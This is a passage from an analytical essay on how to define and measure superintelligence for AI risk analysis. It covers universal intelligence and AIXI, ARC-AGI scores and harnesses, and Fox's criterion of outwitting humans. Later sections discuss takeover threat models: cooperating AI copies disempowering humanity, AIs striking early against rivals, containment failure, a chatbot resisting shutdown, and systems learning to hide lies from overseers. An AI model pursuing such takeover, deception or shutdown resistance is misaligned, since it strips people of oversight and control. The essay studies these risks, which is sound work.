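Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Equal weights wouldn't work for an infinite number of environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

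An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards, each multiplied by the environment's weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a program could simulate.

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. A program that records which actions have brought rewards scores higher, and one that also remembers more and looks further ahead scores higher still. Deep Blue scores below even the simplest of these learning programs, because it can only play chess.

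The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run exactly. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It then calculates the expected total reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest.

### The choice of reference machine

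Suppose that there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The two scores are

$$\Upsilon(A) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.125 \times 0.1 = 0.5875,$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.125 \times 1.0 = 0.5.$$

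A is therefore more intelligent. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an imaginary computer with its own language. If that language has a built-in command for lists, environments made of lists have shorter programs and get more weight.

Suppose another reference machine swaps the complexities of the first and third environments. A then scores 0.2875 and B scores 0.6875, so B is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

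Suppose the third environment is a contest with a human, and the reward is the agent's share of the prize. A gets a tenth of the prize and B gets all of it. A scores higher under the first machine, even though A loses to the human and B wins.

Any of these machines can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program. For many purposes this difference hardly matters, but here a change of two bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by four, which was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

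In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of machine can change scores almost without limit. For any policy that a program could follow, even "do nothing", they design a machine that gives enormous weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but the first time the agent does anything else, its rewards drop to zero forever. By choosing the weights suitably, they can bring the policy's score as close as they like to the maximum.

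The same weights can make AIXI perform badly. If AIXI starts with them, it will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never finds out that other actions are harmless, because it never tries them. Leike and Hutter also describe a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which the first action determines all later reward, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to create, is "entirely subjective".

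One reply is that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that the same problem arises in choosing the standard machine.

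Even with a natural machine, the measure might give very little weight to the environments that matter for risk. An environment containing people, cities and governments would need a long program. If 1,000 bits were enough, about two lines of text, an agent's success there could change its score by at most $2^{-1000}$, a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros. An agent that did well in other environments would probably do well among people too, since both require skill at learning, but its score would be only indirect evidence of that.

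### Approximating the measure

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to run all the shorter candidates. Some of these never finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although they can only check for some patterns.

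Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a working test. Their software writes environments at random in a very simple programming language and discards any that run for too long. Short programs turn up more often, so the test favours simple environments without having to calculate their complexity. An agent's score is its average reward over $N$ sampled environments:

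$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}(\pi, p_i)$$

Here $\hat{V}(\pi,p_i)$ is the reward the agent earned in one trial of program $p_i$. The test runs each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores about zero.

Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 samples. In the longest trials, the agents finished in the expected order, from one that only tracks the average reward of each action up to MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI did worse in shorter trials because it learns slowly. Small changes to the programming language made little difference. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic language, so we can't tell how much a very different language would change the ranking.

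José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a related "anytime" test in 2010. An examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which is more reliable the longer the test runs. The test starts with simple environments and gets harder as the subject succeeds, so in principle it could test an insect, a person or a machine far beyond human level.

Human scores on tests like these are hard to interpret. Legg and Veness report that in one related experiment, people did no better than Q-learning, a basic method that estimates the reward each action leads to in each situation. They suspect that the random patterns in the test suited algorithms better than people. Ordinary IQ tests have a similar problem. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment in which simple programs scored about as well as humans on IQ tests. A program that matches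 people on such a test may be unable to do most of what people do.

### Realistic environments and limited resources

According to *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested two changes to the definition. The first is to judge agents in the real-world environments that people have to deal with, since most possible environments are irrelevant. The second is to give more credit to agents that work quickly and use few resources.

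The first change makes the measure more useful for risk analysis. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts without any knowledge of roads. Self-driving software would drive far better but do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Legg and Veness consider a reference machine that resembles the real world, but they expect it to be much harder to build than a simple one.

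Legg and Hutter reject the second change. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

Suppose we give the contest with a human a weight of 0.8, because it is the most realistic of the three environments, and give the other two 0.1 each. Agent A scores 0.22 and agent B scores 0.9, so B, which wins the contest, now ranks first. But if B uses ten times as much computing power as A, and we divide each score by the computing power used, counting A's as one unit, B's score falls to 0.09. That is below A's 0.22, although B still wins the contest.

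Efficiency matters for risk because a system that needs little compute can run in many copies. But a planner that needs a whole data centre to defeat people is still dangerous, so it makes more sense to report efficiency and ability separately than to combine them in one score.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are from the practice. Suppose two people with the same background learn Spanish, and one becomes fluent after 200 hours and the other after 1,000. The first is more intelligent in this sense, at least at learning languages, although both end up equally skilled.

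Chollet's reason for not measuring skill directly is that developers can buy it by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. To measure how new a task is, he uses program length:

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid T)}{H(S)}$$

Here $S$ is the shortest program that solves the new task well enough, and $T$ is the shortest one that performs perfectly during practice. $H(S)$ is the complexity of $S$, and $H(S \mid T)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ from $T$. If $H(S)$ is 100 bits and $H(S \mid T)$ is 30 bits, the difficulty is 0.3.

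A task can be difficult in this sense because the shortest program that handles past situations may leave out something that future ones require, which is a reason to be careful with Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Legg and Hutter's use of that principle, though it supports their attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making in many environments.

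Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the value of a universal scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but human bodies can't cope with the surface of Venus. Human minds are also specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but much worse at finding the longest. He therefore wants to test AI on tasks that are relevant to humans, using only the kinds of knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as the idea that objects don't suddenly vanish.

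His ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to do this. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In the third, they explore small game worlds without instructions and must discover what the controls do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions needed to solve an environment on first contact. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the score depends on the square of that number, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

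Scores rose quickly in 2026, but they depend heavily on the software around the model, known as a harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

| Model | Set-up | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
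|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official result | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning set to "none" | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands harness | 99.95% |

The last figure comes from Strands Agents, which makes the harness, so it deserves more caution than the others. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The Standard run cost about $26,000 and the better run about $19,000.

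OpenAI thinks that the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up understates what its models can do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. By contrast, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two results come from different harnesses.

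Testing models with the same harness is better for comparing them, while testing a model with the best available harness gives a better idea of what it could do in the world, where its users would choose whatever works best. For risk analysis, knowing what a model could do is more important than comparing it with others, but a harness designed around one benchmark could exaggerate the model's ability at other tasks.

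ARC-AGI-3 also measures only part of what Chollet defined, because it counts a model's actions during the test but not the vast amount of training before it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficiency at acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of this efficiency.

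The main problem with using Chollet's definition for risk analysis is that a skill can be dangerous however a system acquired it. A model that needed a million times as much practice as a person to become a superhuman hacker would count as a very inefficient learner, but its attacks would be no less harmful. Efficient learning matters more in an unfamiliar conflict, where a system has to adapt before people can respond.

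### Software and what interprets it

The effect of harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrates a more general objection to measuring the intelligence of software. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that a program's performance depends on whatever interprets it. He writes $f_1$ for the program, $f_2$ for its interpreter and $f_3$ for the world in which it acts. The result is

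$$f_3(f_2(f_1)),$$

so a claim about the performance of $f_1$ alone is subjective. In the same way, a recipe doesn't determine how good a meal is, because the result also depends on the cook. Bennett compares the idea of a software mind to Descartes's belief that an immaterial mind controls the body, and he calls it "computational dualism". His main example is Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI is only certain to get the top score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

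Bennett's alternative treats mind, body and environment as one system and describes only its inputs and correct outputs. On this view, an intelligent system learns the right behaviour from few examples, and should do so by choosing the least specific rule that fits them, which isn't always the shortest. The theory leads to an upper limit on intelligence that no real system can reach, because physical systems can only represent a finite number of things. Bennett concludes that AGI will be safer and more limited than other theorists expect.

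A limit alone doesn't support the conclusion about safety. Humans are physical systems too, so the same kind of limit applies to them, and Bennett doesn't show that they are close to it. A machine could fall far short of the limit and still be much more capable than people. His point about interpreters is more useful, because it implies that evaluators should test a model together with the hardware, tools and access it will actually have.

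### Optimization power in bits

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization power in bits, which needs neither programs nor rewards, only a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. The agent's optimization power is

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}} \text{ bits.}$$

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 counts as 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Each extra bit halves that fraction. If only one code in a million opens a safe, opening it takes about 20 bits.

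This measure is attractive for risk analysis because it concerns how far an agent can steer events, whatever the agent is made of. But the number depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If an agent wants a lamp to be on and the only outcomes are "on" and "off", success counts as one bit. If we distinguish 1,023 ways for the lamp to be off, the same success counts as 10 bits. Luck can also produce a high figure. Someone who guesses the safe's code at the first attempt gets the same 20 bits as an expert, so we would have to look at many attempts.

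More bits don't necessarily mean more danger, either. Suppose a chess engine finds the one best move out of 30 at each of 40 turns. If we count sequences of moves as outcomes, it achieves

$$40 \times \log_2 30 \approx 196 \text{ bits,}$$

almost ten times as many as a machine that finds the code to a weapons store. The bits also don't record whether anyone resisted. Opening a safe in an empty room earns as many as opening it while guards try to prevent it.

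### The missing danger threshold

The formal work shows that we can define intelligence without referring to human-likeness or consciousness. Legg and Hutter tell critics that properties such as consciousness or understanding matter to their measure only if they affect performance. They likewise count a machine that looks up its responses in an impossibly large table as intelligent if it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

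AIXI also helps make the orthogonality thesis precise. It chooses actions by the same method whether the rewards come from curing patients or making paper clips. This shows that combining high intelligence with either goal is mathematically coherent, but AIXI is an ideal that no computer can run, so it is limited evidence about real machines. Legg and Hutter add that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum reward. Its goals would then conflict with those of people who wanted to take that control away.

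The formulas don't specify a score above which a system becomes dangerous. Fox imagines that humans have a universal intelligence of 3.1 and that we worry about any AI with at least that score. The number is only an illustration, since Legg and Hutter's measure can't exceed 1. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score, and they suggest that some machine learning algorithms might do comparatively well, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. Harmless learning programs could therefore meet a threshold set at the human level.

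A higher threshold could miss dangerous systems. The planner without consciousness might be superhuman in our world but poor at abstract games, which get most of the weight in the measure. The fixed superhuman system might have the same weakness if its abilities came from built-in knowledge of Earth. Universal intelligence does correctly give low scores to the chess engine and the airport train, because both fail in almost every environment except their own.

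Goertzel's realistic environments could reduce these errors, but researchers would have to choose and weight the environments. To justify a threshold, they would also need evidence of how scores relate to success against people trying to stop the system.

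## Outwitting humans when goals conflict

Fox's eighth and last candidate depends on who wins when people try to stop the system, not on a score for intelligence. On this view, the AI to worry about is one that "can outwit us when its goals are pitted against ours".

### Able and motivated

*Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* reaches this criterion by elimination. For each of the other properties, Fox looks for a dangerous system that lacks it or a harmless system that has it. One dangerous example is a system that is superior at everything but cooking, and one harmless example is a self-improving system that stalls. Only superiority in every area is enough for catastrophe, and then only if the system's goals conflict with ours.

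The dangerous systems can all achieve their goals against opposition. Fox imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and which uses guile to overcome everyone who tries to stop it until it has converted the whole solar system into paper clips. The machine outwits us even though it does not know how to prepare cheesecake or why the comedian Benny Hill is funny.

Fox's full phrase is "able and motivated to outwit humans", and both parts are necessary. An AI that could defeat everyone but wants only what people want has no reason to fight them. Fox calls such a system friendly and is also interested in it, since it might cure ageing and hunger. An AI that is motivated but unable, such as a chatbot that tries and fails to talk its operator out of switching it off, is at most a warning of what a more capable system could do.

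A commenter under the essay doubts that most AI would ever be motivated this way. Software that designs aircraft wings looks for the wing that scores best in a simulator, so its goal lies inside the computer and people are not in its way. This is true of a lot of software, and it is a good reason to treat motivation as a separate requirement. The argument is less reassuring about agents that companies build to get results in the world, such as winning customers, because other people care about those results too.

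The airport train and the virus also prevail over people, but Fox says that they don't outwit anyone, because they are not achieving complex goals in complex environments. The difference becomes clear when people resist. If the passenger presses the emergency button, the train stops and doesn't try anything else. Viruses are a harder case because they can evolve resistance to a drug. But the mutations happen by chance and spread only once people are using the drug, so the virus isn't planning.

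Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar distinction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to resist being cleaned up. He considers pathogens and computer viruses a closer comparison to power-seeking AI because they are optimised to spread, but they also lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

### Four questions

Read literally, Fox's criterion includes the chess engine, which checkmates an opponent who is doing everything possible to prevent it, and a chatbot that swindles one pensioner. We need to ask four questions to separate these cases from a takeover.

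1. **Against whom?** Deceiving one person is much easier than deceiving a company with an audit department, a state with an intelligence service, or humanity as a whole.
2. **With what resources on each side?** Money, computers, weapons, allies and time can make up for a lack of intelligence. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without any superhuman ability.
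3. **Over what stakes?** The chess engine can win only a game.
4. **With what probability of success?** A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing at cards is trivial, but the same chance of human extinction is not.

We can combine the four questions in one expression:

$$p = P(\text{AI } A \text{ achieves } G \mid R_A, D, R_D)$$

Here $G$ is the outcome at stake, $D$ stands for the defenders, and $R_A$ and $R_D$ are the resources of the AI and the defenders. The system meets the criterion if $p$ is above a threshold, which the user of the definition has to choose.

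Only one of the five things that determine $p$ is the AI itself. The criterion therefore describes a relation between an AI and its opponents, and an AI can start or stop meeting it without changing. For example, $p$ falls if a bank repairs the flaw that an AI would have used to rob it, and rises if the bank lets the AI approve payments. Sotala gives the example of biological weapons, where the skill needed to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. Carlsmith expects that future defenders will have much better ways of detecting and restraining AI than people had in 2021, some of them based on AI. But a hostile system might find other hostile systems to cooperate with.

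This criterion is less convenient than a test score because its results can go out of date. An evaluator who finds in January that a model could not defeat a company's security team can't assume it still couldn't in June, when the model may have more tools and the team may have fewer staff.

### Ratings and repeated attempts

Chess players already have a measure of relative ability. In the Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

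$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A 400-point lead gives about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives about 0.99. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

Suppose that an AI and its human opponents had ratings of this kind for real conflicts, and that every contest ended in a win or a loss. The expected score would then be the probability of winning. A plan may have many stages that all have to succeed. With a 400-point lead, an AI that must win ten contests in a row succeeds with probability

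$$0.91^{10} \approx 0.39.$$

It is the overwhelming favourite in every contest, but the plan as a whole will probably fail.

In other situations, people are the ones who have to succeed every time. If they face 100 independent attempts and stop each with probability 0.99, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The table compares the two situations for a series of ten contests.

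| AI's rating compared with the defenders' | Wins a single contest | Wins all ten | Wins at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points lower | 9% | Almost 0% | 61% |
| Equal | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 400 points higher | 91% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 800 points higher | 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

An AI that is much weaker than the defenders but has to win only once has a 61% chance of succeeding, compared with 39% for an AI that is much stronger but has to win every time. A definition based only on which side is more intelligent would wrongly rank the stronger AI as the greater threat.

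These calculations assume that the contests are independent, which they often won't be. If people shut the system down after its first failure, it doesn't get the other 99 attempts. If all 100 attempts rely on the same weakness, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds is close to 1% rather than 63%. Chess ratings also assume that both sides start with the same pieces, and a strong player who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker one. Nobody can calculate a rating for a conflict with humanity, because there are no past games to base it on.

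Yudkowsky has proposed a stricter relation between an agent and an observer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on a reference site about AI safety, calls an agent "efficient" relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. You can't foresee that its estimates will be too high or too low, and you can't think of a better way to achieve its goals. An ordinary chess player should regard a modern chess program as efficient, and so should conclude that its moves are good even when they look foolish. A grandmaster with hours to study the position might sometimes find a better move, so the program is not efficient relative to them.

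The program would still win the match, so an AI can outwit someone without being efficient. Efficiency doesn't guarantee victory either, because an agent in a hopeless position can choose the best available move and still lose. A commenter under the article makes the broader point that being smarter in every way is enough to produce many interesting effects, though almost none of them require it.

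In the article, efficiency also distinguishes superintelligences from companies. Companies clearly make predictable errors, since a company's share price often rises when it fires a chief executive whose mistakes outsiders had noticed for years. They can still outwit customers and sometimes governments. This is consistent with the four questions, because a company can win some contests without any chance of defeating humanity.

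### How large an advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary, they are:

- improving its own intelligence;
- strategic planning;
- social manipulation;
- hacking;
- technology research;
- making money.

An AI might begin with one of these superpowers and use it to acquire others, for example by using its skill at AI research to give itself social skills. Bostrom defines the superpowers relative to other agents nearby, so an AI could lose its hacking superpower if its rivals became equally good at hacking.

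Bostrom also uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages that would enable an AI to achieve "complete world domination". An AI with this advantage would presumably have a probability close to 1 of prevailing against everyone else.

Sotala thinks this standard is too high for risk analysis. An AI that could never have dominated the world might still launch an attack that kills hundreds of millions of people before it fails. He therefore defines a "major strategic advantage" as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An AI could reach this lower level through a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. The chapter that his essay summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic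 AI Risk*, argues that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence.

The lower standard also matters because an AI might not wait until it is sure of winning. Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and would have a 60% chance in a year. If there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will act first and spoil its plans, its chance of success from waiting is only

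$$0.1 \times 0.6 = 6\%.$$

An AI with rivals may do better by acting now, even though it will probably fail. Its motivation to fight therefore depends partly on its competitors, and a world with many rival AIs could suffer several failed but very destructive attempts.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone without being individually smarter than people. He supposes that in about 2036 a developer trains a system that can do roughly anything a remote worker could do. Because training takes far more computing power than running the finished system, he estimates that the developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy more computers.

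Karnofsky concludes that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". A balance of power between companies with different AIs wouldn't protect people if all the AIs cooperated against humans. He accepts that people could switch off servers but doubts this would be enough against so many AIs.

The whole scenario depends on the AIs cooperating with each other, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. He asks whether AIs could win and leaves their motivation for later. Copies that stayed loyal to different owners would be on different sides.

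If Karnofsky is right, evaluators need to consider the whole group of systems that might cooperate, because each may look harmless alone. The same applies to the emulated person and her fast copies. "Outwit" is not quite the right word for their case, since the copies might win mainly through numbers. But Fox's underlying concern is an AI that achieves its goals against our will, and numbers are one resource that helps it do so.

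### The contest in a risk model

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, place such a contest within a larger model of risk. They use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top, with the events that could combine to cause it underneath. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough.

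In this tree, a catastrophe occurs only if an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions, so all six in the table must hold.

| The AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | The AI uses it to cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | People fail to make the AI's goals safe |
| People build an AI that can start the process | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
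| Containment fails | Nothing deters the AI |

The two columns correspond roughly to "able" and "motivated". Most of the contest falls under containment, which Barrett and Baum use to mean anything that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage. Containment includes restrictions on the AI, other AIs that hold it in check, and improvements in human ability that help people keep up. Improving human ability reduces the risk without changing the AI, as we should expect if the criterion is a relation between the AI and humans. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an AI that already had a decisive advantage, which would rule out deterrence as a fallback if containment failed.

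Barrett and Baum don't assign probabilities to the conditions. Doing so would be difficult because ability and motivation, though separate conditions, can't be treated as independent. An AI with unsafe goals has a reason to fight containment, whereas an AI with safe goals may not try. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that containment fails 40% of the time and that 30% of AIs have unsafe goals. If the two were independent, both would happen in 12% of cases. But if containment fails 80% of the time against unsafe AIs, both happen in 24% of cases, even if the overall failure rate is still 40%.

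The model covers only AIs that reach superiority in all respects by improving themselves, because Barrett and Baum wanted to study that scenario. It leaves out the fixed superhuman system and the system that is superior in everything but cooking. Someone using the outwitting criterion could replace the first two conditions in the left column with "people build an AI that could win if nothing contained it". The rest of the tree would work much the same way.

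### Checking before the contest

The most obvious practical objection to the criterion is that people may learn whether an AI can defeat them only when it does. A defender could reply that people often judge what something can do before it happens, as when engineers say that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes without loading it until it collapses. But engineers have a theory of bridges and long experience of how steel fails, and nobody has a comparable theory that connects an AI's measurable skills with victory over a state.

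Carlsmith's approach is to look for properties that people could check earlier. The systems that worry him meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
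- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or lost power over people and its surroundings.

AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is an agentic planner in this sense, but its model of the world covers only the board. A strategically aware system could answer a question such as "What would happen if I had more computing power?" about as well as a person could, and would use the answer in its plans. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it uses plans to choose its own outputs. A system doesn't have to be conscious, improve itself or excel at everything to meet the conditions.

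Evaluators can investigate these conditions before a catastrophe, although planning may be hard to detect. A system that meets all three wouldn't necessarily win, because Carlsmith deliberately aims for conditions that are closer to necessary than to sufficient. He has never heard of a good capability threshold that is both, and he doubts that one exists. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also doesn't offer a neat necessary and sufficient definition, because an AI could be powerful in several different ways.

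In 2021, he thought there was about a 65% chance that people would be able to build such systems at an affordable cost by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that the whole argument would hold, ending in an existential catastrophe. The argument also requires that people have strong incentives to build the systems, that safe ones are much harder to build, that some systems seek power in harmful ways, and that they succeed in disempowering humanity. In May 2022, he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

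Another of Yudkowsky's ideas shows the danger of judging a system by its official job. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* calls an AI "relevant" if it is powerful enough to change the overall situation of Earth-originating intelligent life, for better or worse. An AI permitted only to prove or disprove one mathematical conjecture is normally irrelevant, however brilliant it is. That classification makes sense for judging how much good an obedient AI could do. But if an AI may disobey, the restriction limits its actions only if people can enforce it, which depends on whether the AI can outwit them.

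Early failures might help evaluators. Carlsmith expects that weaker systems would make some attempts to gain power that people notice and stop, and he calls these "warning shots". They would be valuable evidence, especially if they came years before the first system that could win. But he gives three reasons not to rely on them:

1. People may notice a problem without being able to solve it. Punishing a system for the lies that people catch might teach it only to avoid lies that people would catch.
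2. More capable systems can better predict which attempts would fail. A period without incidents could mean that the systems have become safer or that they have become more careful.
3. Some developers may go ahead anyway for profit or power. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change is still getting worse.

Karnofsky adds a comparison with revolutions, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. In Sotala's scenario, rival AIs act early to avoid being overtaken. This would give clearer warnings, but millions of people might die in the first one.

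The criterion therefore describes well what people should try to prevent, but it is hard for an inspector to apply. A law that banned systems able to disempower humanity would still need a list of measurable properties to stand in for that ability. Lawmakers can at least choose those properties for their relevance to a conflict with humans, which is a better guide than human-likeness or a high average score.

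Fox's wording also comes close to making danger part of the definition, which would leave a sceptic nothing to dispute. A better definition would cover only what a system is "able" to do and leave its motivation as a question for evidence.

### Catastrophes without a contest

A second objection is that AI could cause a catastrophe without outwitting anyone. Deliberate misuse is the simplest example. If a terrorist uses a savant program to design a pathogen, the program has no goal that conflicts with ours. We could treat the terrorist and the program as a single agent that is both able and motivated, but then we could no longer learn anything about the AI in particular from the criterion.

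Gradual disempowerment is a harder case. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden jump in AI capability or a coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, so they eventually collapse if they don't meet people's basic needs.

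AI could weaken people's influence over companies and governments. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does most of the work, people lose the wages that pay for that spending, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that insist on human decision-makers lose business to companies that don't. The winners can then use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

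Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps through government payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Making every AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, since the pressure comes from competition between companies and between states.

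Gradual loss of control does not require any AI to outwit humans. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and emphasises that it involves many agents and has no single defining event. Much of the defence against it would also be different, consisting of managing how society uses AI and making sure that people can meet their needs.

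Treating the whole economy as the opponent does not rescue the criterion, because an economy does not make plans to overcome resistance. A commenter under Sotala's essay suggests a similar treatment, noting that people created and maintain the global economy but don't really control it. But if the criterion covered the economy, it would have to cover the virus as well.

The expression for $p$ explains part of the danger. If people tried to take back control late in the process, they would have less money, less political influence and fewer essential jobs than they have now. $R_D$ would have fallen, so an AI that could not have defeated people at the start might be able to by the end, even if it were no more intelligent.

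Whether this is likely depends on several uncertain assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. It is also unclear who would end up with the power. The people who own AI companies might become a small and very powerful group, in which case not all humans would be disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, leaving even the owners with little real control.

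For analyzing gradual disempowerment, defining superintelligence as outperforming humans at everything is more useful than Fox's definition. An AI would replace people throughout the economy by being better or cheaper at their work, as Hanson's emulated workers would be. Even an inability to replace chefs would matter slightly, because chefs would keep their wages. People worried about this risk therefore have a reason to track how many kinds of work AI can take over, even while no AI could outwit a government.

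## Whether greater intelligence wins conflicts with people

Under the outwitting criterion, who wins depends separately on the AI's abilities and each side's resources. The criterion doesn't specify how far an advantage in ability can make up for a disadvantage in money, weapons or access. If greater ability can make up for almost any disadvantage, every sufficiently intelligent system is a worry. Otherwise, people could let AI become very capable and concentrate on keeping it from gaining power.

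### Intelligence or power

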